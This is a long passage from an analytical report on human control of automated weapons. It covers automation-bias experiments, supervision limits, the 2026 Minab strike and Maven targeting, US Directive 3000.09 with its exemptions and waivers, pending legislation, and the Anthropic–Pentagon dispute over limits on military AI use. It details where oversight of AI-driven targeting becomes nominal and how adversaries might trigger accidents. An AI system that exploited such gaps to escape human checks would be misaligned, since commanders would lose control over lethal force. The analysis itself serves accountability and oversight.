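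Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Other writers, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, require a human decision shortly before every attack. Their rule is easier to check, but an officer who approves attacks by reflex would satisfy it. The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" also allows people to decide in advance. It leaves open how much judgment is appropriate, while the two conditions specify what must be true of the system and the people responsible for it.

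| Example | Does a person approve each attack? | Does the system respond to the relevant reasons? | Does someone understand it and accept responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained officer sets limits for a ship's gun, which fires automatically over empty sea | No | Yes, while the sea stays empty | Yes |
| An officer approves six shots in 30 seconds on a system nobody has explained | Yes | Doubtful | No |
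| A commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers | Possibly | Yes, to the commander's bad reasons | Yes |

The last row follows from the theory, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that result. Meaningful control makes it possible to hold the commander responsible for a crime, but does not prevent the crime. The theory also doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond, so two officers could both accept the theory and still disagree about whether the same gun is under meaningful control.

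A NATO research team divided control into six factors that vary by degree and are easier to measure. Boardman and McNeish list them as freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. In 2024, the captain of the Gettysburg was free to hold fire but badly misunderstood the situation.

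### How people use a machine's advice

People who rely on automation may act on its bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because it gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military identification, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

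Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

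Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

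The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. This result is more encouraging than that of the Taiwan war game, in which a system's stated accuracy had no clear effect on the experts' choices.

The cadets' training may explain their results, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and they took the test in 2025. The public had taken it three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The cadets also got 77% of answers correct when practising the task, against 52% for the public, although the adjusted estimates allow for this.

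Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably overstates algorithm aversion. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI, which gives about 1,560 and 524. If the totals include all of those rounds, a participant who was right, heard correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it.

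In both experiments, people made their own judgment before they saw the advice. An air-defence operator often sees the computer's label first, which probably makes independent judgment harder, so real crews could be more prone to automation bias than the people in these experiments.

The experiments also could not measure errors of omission. These matter most in supervising automatic fire, because the supervisor's job is to notice when something is wrong. People do this badly over long periods. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second.

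Reliable machines can make supervisors less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Armed forces still have reason to prefer reliable machines, because fewer machine errors can outweigh the loss of alertness. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 1,000 engagements and its supervisor catches half of them, so one in 2,000 gets through. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one in 10,000 and the supervisor, now less alert, catches only a tenth of them, about one in 11,000 gets through. The second arrangement is much safer, but almost all of that safety comes from the machine.

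### How much can one person supervise?

Researchers who study operators of several robots use a simple formula for the number one person can handle:

number of systems ≈ 1 + (time a system can be left alone ÷ attention it then needs)

If each system can run safely for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one supervisor can handle 1 + 60 ÷ 15 = 5 systems. While the first system runs alone, the supervisor has time to attend to the four others before returning to it.

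Five is an upper limit because it leaves the supervisor no time to rest, think or deal with anything unexpected. The limit falls sharply under attack. If each system can then run alone for only 15 seconds and needs 30 seconds of attention, the formula gives 1.5, so the supervisor can properly handle only one. A force that assigns five systems to each supervisor based on a quiet day will have too few supervisors during an attack.

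Approving individual shots is harder still, because each has a deadline. Suppose six engagements appear together, each needs 8 seconds of review, and the crew must decide on all of them within 30 seconds. One officer has time to fully review only three. The other three go ahead without a full review or not at all. The officer could spend 5 seconds on each of the six, but none would get a full review. In either case, if the officer pressed the button every time, the log would contain six human approvals.

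### The Minab school and the speed of targeting

The 2026 war with Iran made review under pressure a public controversy. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school beside a Revolutionary Guards compound in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at more than 170. Because the strike was part of an offensive campaign, it is evidence about how people check a machine-assisted process, not about automated defence itself.

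American forces used AI in the campaign. According to Klare, senior officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Amnesty International (2026) examined satellite images showing that a wall already separated the school from the compound in December 2025.

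The evidence of American responsibility is strong but unofficial. Citing an unnamed official, Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had still not directly accepted blame. O'Connor found in late November that the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Accounts of what went wrong also come mostly from unnamed sources. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, the military missed an analyst's note about changes at the site, and its targeting systems did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report in which three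 sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software for "expediency". It matters whether the military missed or ignored information, because officers who never saw the note needed better data, while officials who dismissed the warnings already had a reason to stop.

There is no public proof that an AI model chose the school. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part. But human error would not rule out a contribution from the software, because a program that turns a database entry into a strike plan within minutes can also make an old mistake lead to an attack sooner. Futurism reported that investigators were examining whether AI or other data-processing tools were to blame.

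A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but more time was available to review each one because many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war. The number of reviewers matters more than this average. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven had earlier matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared the review of 1,000 targets over an eight-hour shift, they would have just under ten minutes for each. Half an hour for each would require 63 people, which a large military can provide.

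*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony given on 16 September to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. The testimony gives good reasons for concern but does not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

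There is also little evidence on Maven's overall effect. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not show that the software caused it, since a military may adopt new tools just as it begins to strike more often.

Errors can also enter before targeting begins. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report, produced with AI and circulated during the war, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report set off military planning. An officer acting on such a report may not know that AI was involved, and so may have no reason to guard against automation bias.

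### Which remedies suit air defence?

Planners could easily have postponed the Minab strike to check a newer photograph, because the school posed no imminent threat. An attacking force can therefore limit the targets it approves each day to the number its staff can review. A ship's crew cannot control how many missiles the enemy fires, but it can add reviewers. In the earlier example, two officers could finish all six reviews in 24 seconds if each had a console and knew which three tracks to take.

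Better displays can also save time. If a clearer screen cut each review from 8 seconds to 5, one officer could barely finish all six in 30 seconds. The screen should put the facts most likely to reveal a mistake beside the button, such as whether an aircraft is climbing or when someone last checked the intelligence. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that displays work best when they prompt people to check the output independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Independent checks take time, so this advice suits planners better than a crew that has only seconds to decide.

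Training should include plenty of machine errors, so that operators do not learn to expect perfection. Airport security staff already train with software that occasionally inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. Doing the same on a live air-defence screen would be dangerous, because operators could mistake the exercise for a real attack, as happened in the American false alarm of 1979. The crew would need to practise with the weapons physically disconnected.

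A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers see the same data. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the errors that are visible on the screen. Two independent reviewers would miss 4%. But if half of all errors come from outdated data and are not visible on the screen, one reviewer misses 60% of all errors and two still miss 52%. Semafor made the same point about Minab, where reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

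A second reviewer therefore needs a separate source, such as recent satellite images or air traffic control data. US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares old and new images of every target could help, but it would not have helped at Minab if, as CNN's sources said, officials were already ignoring warnings. A warning about old intelligence should block the strike until a named person clears it.

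Someone also has to check the results. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the risk depends most on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, and less on whether a person or a machine decides. For air defence, this means comparing every engagement, including those that seemed to go well, with flight records and wreckage.

None of these remedies gives one officer time to examine each shot in a supersonic missile raid. Boardman and McNeish conclude that setting the operating limits and mode in advance may be the only feasible form of control when a close-in defence must react too quickly for a person to intervene, or when one person has too many systems to supervise.

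### Is control exercised hours earlier only nominal?

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if a supervisor cannot intervene in real time. An officer may set a gun's limits at six in the evening, and the gun may fire around midnight at an object the officer has never seen. The objection is that the officer authorised a type of event, but nobody decided to fire that particular shot.

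The objection is right that an officer who sets limits in advance doesn't know the particular tracks the system will face. But an officer who has 5 seconds for each of six tracks also knows very little about them. The officer who spent 20 minutes on the limits could study the shipping routes, question the engineers and refuse to allow automatic fire. By most of the NATO team's six measures, that officer had more control than the one with 5 seconds per track. The exception is understanding of the situation, which gets worse in the hours after the limits are set.

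This loss depends on how quickly the surroundings change. If important changes happen at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance of at least one within *t* hours is:

1 − *e*^(−*t*/10)

This gives a 2.5% chance that the decision is out of date after 15 minutes, 18% after two hours and 55% after eight. So unless someone has checked it, the evening's decision is more likely than not to be out of date by two in the morning. Near a busy airport, where the surroundings might change every hour, the chance would reach 22% within 15 minutes.

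Advance control can also become nominal when commanders have too much to assess. An officer who signs the default settings every evening without reading them has no more control than one who presses the button by reflex. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including the likely presence of civilians, how well the weapon can comply with the law, whether staff can switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could take it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will be able to judge all this just because a procedure requires it.

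Armed forces can test for this. Before a watch, trainers could show the officer 20 recorded tracks and ask which ones the system would fire at under the settings for that watch. An officer who often gets them wrong does not understand the system well enough to authorise it. Inspectors could also count how often officers change or reject the proposed limits. If officers never do so, whether in calm seas or beside a busy port, the limits probably do not reflect anyone's reasons.

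The supervisor on watch still has time, before an attack begins, to look for signs that the assumptions behind the limits no longer hold, such as a ferry off its route or a failed data link, and to take the system out of automatic mode. This job replaces judging six tracks in 30 seconds. Whoever sets the limits must write down the assumptions so that the next watch knows what to look for.

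## Who decides within a state what these systems may do?

The officer who sets a gun's limits before a watch can choose only from the options other people have allowed. Military lawyers have reviewed the weapon, officials have approved and bought it, and senior commanders have issued rules of engagement, which are orders on when forces may fire. If the gun hits the wrong aircraft, investigators have to work out which of these people could have prevented it.

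### From the law to the operator

States that have joined the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its policy requires a similar legal review. Reviewers can reject a weapon that nobody could aim lawfully, but they cannot settle whether a lawful gun is safe to leave in automatic mode near a particular airport on a given night.

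Rules of engagement come closer to addressing who decides what these systems may do, and they are often stricter than the law. A standing rule also gives every American unit commander the right and duty to defend the unit, so a captain under missile attack can usually order automatic fire without asking a superior.

In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado aircraft, and the accident gives an idea of what each decision can and cannot catch. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the accident.

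| Decision | Who makes it in the United States | What it might have changed for the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Probably nothing, since a battery that shoots at missiles is a lawful weapon |
| Approval to develop and field | Acquisition officials and, for some autonomous weapons, senior leaders | Tests against friendly jets could have exposed the broad missile criteria |
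| Rules of engagement | The defence secretary and senior commanders | They could have required a second source of identification |
| Mode and operating limits | The unit's commander, within higher orders | The battery could have held fire until its communications equipment arrived |
| The engagement | The crew or the system | The crew could have waited for the track to change |
| Investigation | The armed service, sometimes with an outside panel | Nothing for this aircraft, but better criteria for the next one |

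The crew had about a minute, whereas the people who wrote and tested the missile criteria had years, which is a good reason to put the most demanding checks early in the chain.

### Two approvals for some autonomous weapons

The main early check in the United States is the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Three people must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

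The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists what the three officials must verify at each review. At the first, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and allows commanders to exercise appropriate judgment, and that there is a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check that tests have covered realistic conditions and a resourceful enemy, and that engineers have shown they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

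An approval covers only the weapon that officials reviewed. A new version has to go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ". This rule is sensible for a new missile but hard to apply to a classifier that engineers retrain every few weeks, because each retraining changes the software and the directive does not define how much change is substantial.

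### Why most automated defences skip the review

Four kinds of use are exempt. The first is the supervised defence of occupied bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against fast or massed attacks. The second is the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles against any attack. These two exemptions apply only to defences that attack nothing but equipment. The third is the use of semi-autonomous weapons that are not intended to have an autonomous mode. The fourth is the use of non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming, which does not need a supervisor.

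The exemption removes only the two senior approvals. The armed services must still test an exempt weapon, train its operators and review its legality. Having three very senior people study every upgrade to a ship's gun that navies have used since 1980 would also be a poor use of their time.

But the exemption covers the systems with the worst documented record. In 2003 Patriot was a supervised weapon that defended occupied bases against fast missiles, so a similar battery would not need senior approval today. The review is meant for novel weapons, but the accidents happened when an established weapon was used in unfamiliar conditions.

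A weapon's own programme can also decide that the weapon is exempt from review. The directive calls for officials to document that decision, but they do not need the three reviewers to agree. If a service asks, a working group of officials from across the department will advise on whether a weapon needs review.

The 2023 revision widened the exemption to cover networked defence, in which the supervisor and the weapon are in different places. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and nobody was on site. The text does not settle this. It defines a supervised weapon as one *designed* to let an operator intervene, and losing the link does not change the weapon's design. But a stricter reader could argue that a weapon no longer counts as supervised when nobody can reach it.

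The 2012 version of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. That rule would have helped here, but the 2023 text omits it and keeps only the general duty to break off or seek more input.

Commanders in the field may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption unless the senior officials approve. For example, a base commander could not, without that approval, take a gun the department had exempted for use against drones and set it to fire automatically at intruders on foot. This rule is an obstacle to the temptation Enemark described, of handing over a critical function with a switch, but it depends on someone noticing the violation.

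### Waivers, and how little is public

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of four senior officials asks. The waiver does not cover the rest of the directive, so the services still have to design the weapon for appropriate levels of human judgment, test it and conduct a legal review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

Little is public about how officials have used the process. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed before the 2023 update that nobody had yet triggered the full process. The review therefore produced no decisions in its first decade that could show whether it works.

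DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after Directive 3000.09 was updated, the US Department of Defense repeatedly declined to discuss reviews of any particular weapon and gave no explicit reason. One official said only that the review process had started and that the details were classified.

Congress has given itself access to more information about these decisions than the public has. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe three reporting requirements, each from a different year's defence policy act. The act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of each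 waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in the third requirement. Officials do not have to tell Congress again if they extend a waiver beyond its expected end, so an emergency measure could last for years after a single notice.

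The directive also has no procedure for investigating a mistaken shot, and it does not require the people who approved a weapon to review it after it kills the wrong person. It does provide for collecting data from weapons in use. The military services investigate friendly fire under their general accident rules, and the department's law-of-war policy covers possible violations, though an honest misidentification may not be one.

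Applying rules like these also requires staff. In 2022, the Pentagon assigned an office to oversee its responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The finding comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that officials told the auditors AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The directive makes those guidelines a condition of approval, but it requires three named people to confirm that a project has met them only if the weapon goes through the senior review.

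### The 2026 rewrite

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The order left the directive unchanged but removed the limits that companies had written into contracts, leaving only those set by law and department policy. Basumallik and colleagues quote an AI strategy memo that Hegseth issued the same day: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

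The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the department's Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems, as well as faster adoption and fewer barriers. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify whether the new directive should keep the senior review, the exemption or the waiver.

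In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, saw more continuity than change and thought an update made sense, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the speed. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) put six questions:

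1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that starts with an AI recommendation?
2. Has the department assessed whether enemies want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to get American forces expelled from allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against manipulation designed to cause such accidents?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
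5. Have allies received briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Who is working on reducing civilian harm from these systems?

The second and third questions also point to a political motive for sending false signals. An enemy that tricks a battery into shooting down an airliner might gain more from the loss of the base than from any damage to the battery.

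Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published about a week after the letter, reported that he had not heard back. A defence official did tell NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is a common misreading of the directive, and during a rewrite, members of Congress who believe it could think they are defending an existing rule.

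The 90 days ended on 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text was still the latest publicly known version. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, although the law would then require it to brief the defence committees. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the revision loosens the rules, tightens them or mainly clarifies the wording.

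### Counter-drone rules and a new command

While the rewrite was pending, Hegseth changed officials' incentives on the use of counter-drone weapons. His memo of 5 November 2026 instructs them to record any delay or refusal of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction", and to report it to the task force that coordinates the department's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026), who saw the memo, quotes Hegseth in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* as writing that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. The memo updated orders from late September. Vincent quotes a task force spokesperson as saying of those earlier orders that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

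There is good reason to record delays, because unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and an official who refuses a request seldom sees the damage that a refusal can do. But the instruction does not cover mistaken approvals. An official who approves a poorly tested jammer that then disrupts a hospital's radio network does not have to log a "risk of action". Recording both kinds of risk would let the department compare them.

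Legal reviews continue under the memo, and units send completed reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An earlier version of the memo included a named deputy general counsel in coordinating a fielding review, but a corrected version dropped that line. The department did not explain the change, which may reflect a reorganisation more than a decision to reduce oversight.

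Hegseth also plans a new headquarters for uncrewed and autonomous forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs American forces in operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in a basic form by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no legislation.

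The command would have "service-like authorities", which could blur the directive's division between developing weapons and using them. At present the services develop most weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders use them within the limits of the approval, though Special Operations Command already does both. A new command that also did both would have a strong interest in getting its own products into use, so the senior review would become more important as an outside check. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost but not human judgment. That is weak evidence about how the command would behave, since mission statements are short and the directive would bind it anyway.

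### What Congress might put into law

A directive is easy to change, because the department that has to obey it also writes it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of the directive into law through the defence policy bill for 2027. According to Liang, the text would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an engagement. Fail-safe mechanisms would have to make manual control possible, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology elsewhere.

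The repository would fill the largest gap in the evidence on automated defence only if it also counted ordinary engagements. Five mistaken shots would be an error rate of 10% if the system had fired 50 times, but 0.1% if it had fired 5,000.

The fail-safe requirement suits some defences better than others. Manual control is a useful fallback for a battery tracking one slow drone. But when a supersonic missile is 20 seconds away, an operator who is suddenly handed control may not be able to respond in time.

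The House committee's version is shorter. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and let it decide most of the content. Basumallik and colleagues note that the House version would still require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. They add that the Senate version does not mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be allowed.

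Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter than either and differs from the directive on several points that matter for defensive systems.

| Issue | Directive (2023) | HALO Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon with an autonomous mode that users promise not to use | Exempt if nobody intends the mode for use | Needs review if it has the capability |
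| Supervised defence near dense population or essential civilian infrastructure | Exempt | Needs review of whether it can tell military targets from civilian ones |
| Lost communications on an uncrewed platform | No specific rule | No new targets without an operator's prior selection |
| Responsibility for an engagement | Commanders and operators in general | One designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements |
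| Records of how the system chose a target | Technology and data must be auditable | Detailed enough for a review after the engagement |

The first row would apply to a drone that can complete a mission alone but whose users call it semi-autonomous. The HALO Act would classify such a drone by its abilities, regardless of its users' intentions.

The second row covers automatic fire in defence of a city, the hardest disagreement between the ICRC and the armed forces. The bill would allow it after a review, which is more practical than a ban. But batteries and ships move, and no one reviewing a destroyer before fielding can foresee every port it might defend. Services would therefore have to review almost every mobile system or check again before each deployment.

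The bill makes one designated commander accountable, but it chooses the wrong person. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain with command authority over the system, who could be a distant admiral who has never seen the settings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that responsibility requires someone who both understands the system and accepts the consequences. The officer who approved the operating limits is a better candidate, and the admiral should be answerable for that officer's training.

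None of the three proposals was law by the summer. The Senate sent the HALO Act to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June, and two days later the committee finished its own text, which draws mainly on a different bill. In July, Basumallik and colleagues wrote that negotiations over the defence bill were under way and expected that the final wording might differ substantially. Liang adds that the Senate text relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these weapons, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, a problem that no wording can solve.

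### Britain, NATO and China

The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds that the American, British and NATO standards use different phrases but rest on the same body of law. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people can exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance, so a British ship's gun may fire automatically, as an American one may. Unlike the United States, Britain has a treaty obligation to review new weapons.

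In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, accountability and reliability. The alliance does not license its members' weapons, and each government still decides what its own forces may do. This can cause trouble when allied batteries share a network, because a country that requires a person to approve each shot may be passing radar tracks to a country that does not.

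China has published principles, but no directive like the American one, which names the officials who must approve a weapon. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, almost any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable. Outsiders therefore learn little from the paper about how Chinese commanders control the automatic defences on their own ships. They also know little about particular American reviews, which are secret, but they can at least compare American conduct with a detailed public rule.

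### May a supplier set limits?

The company that built a language model can have a say in how a military uses it, because the company may run the model on rented servers, update it and attach conditions to its use. The maker of a naval gun has no say in where the crew points it. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over such conditions.

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models under terms that ruled out their use for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". According to Nguyen and Horowitz, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the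 next day. Claude helped to organise the first day's attacks, according to NOTUS, so the armed forces were relying heavily on a supplier they had just declared a risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while that case continued. These early rulings concerned how the government may treat a company that refuses its terms, and neither decided whether a supplier may limit the military use of its product.

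OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and relied on existing rules and technical restrictions instead of a separate ban. The contract language OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. American policy does not require a person to approve each engagement, so this clause alone forbids little. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, including the 2023 directive, so relaxing the directive later would not weaken the contract's limits.

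The technical restrictions may matter more. OpenAI said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have employees with security clearances involved. A missile that must work without a data link cannot depend on a cloud model. But cloud-only access does not rule out software on a server that picks targets for many connected weapons, and CSIS expects much of target selection to move to such servers.

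The first argument for leaving these decisions to the government is that it is accountable. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but nobody elects a company's chief executive. A supplier that can withdraw its product could also decide the outcome of a battle, and no commander could accept a defence that depends on calling the supplier first. The Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials had asked Anthropic about using Claude against an incoming nuclear missile and felt that they had been told to call the company first. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

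To address this fear, the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to exceptions of up to a year. The rule against unapproved changes helps containment as well as readiness, because an unannounced update can invalidate earlier test results.

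The case for giving the maker a say is that it sees its model fail across many customers and may know about weaknesses that a buyer's tests would miss. Anthropic's stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons was largely that current models are not reliable enough, and it did not rule out such weapons permanently. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers can be an excellent assistant to a planner, but it would make about one mistake a day if it had to classify the 960 tracks that cross the invented battery's area daily. A lawful use may still be unreliable, because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no maximum error rate.

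Both arguments are persuasive because they concern different questions. The government has the better claim to decide when force is justified, while the maker has the better claim to say what its product can do and is free to decline a sale. The designation was the weakest part of the government's position, since the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor without calling the refusal a security threat. Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies. Anthropic's position was weakest where a private contract settled a matter of public policy. Two companies' contracts set different limits on the same armed forces, and a third company might set none.

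Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, at least on domestic surveillance, and to put the revised weapons rules into law once they exist. For automated defences, Congress could also require a company that sells a model for use in a weapon to give its failure data and recommended limits to the officials who conduct the senior review. The officials could overrule the company's advice but would have to record why, and investigators would have that record if the weapon later fired at the wrong aircraft.

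## What have states agreed with one another to prevent machine-driven escalation?

A directive or an act of Congress restrains only one country's weapons, but escalation involves at least two countries. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or military AI. The rules that bind governments are the general laws of war and a few Cold War agreements on ships, missiles and nuclear accidents, which apply whether a person or a computer is in control. Almost all the promises governments have made to one another about military AI are declarations, which they can drop without breaking any law. Other measures, including a treaty on autonomous weapons, are still proposals.

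### What the Geneva talks have produced

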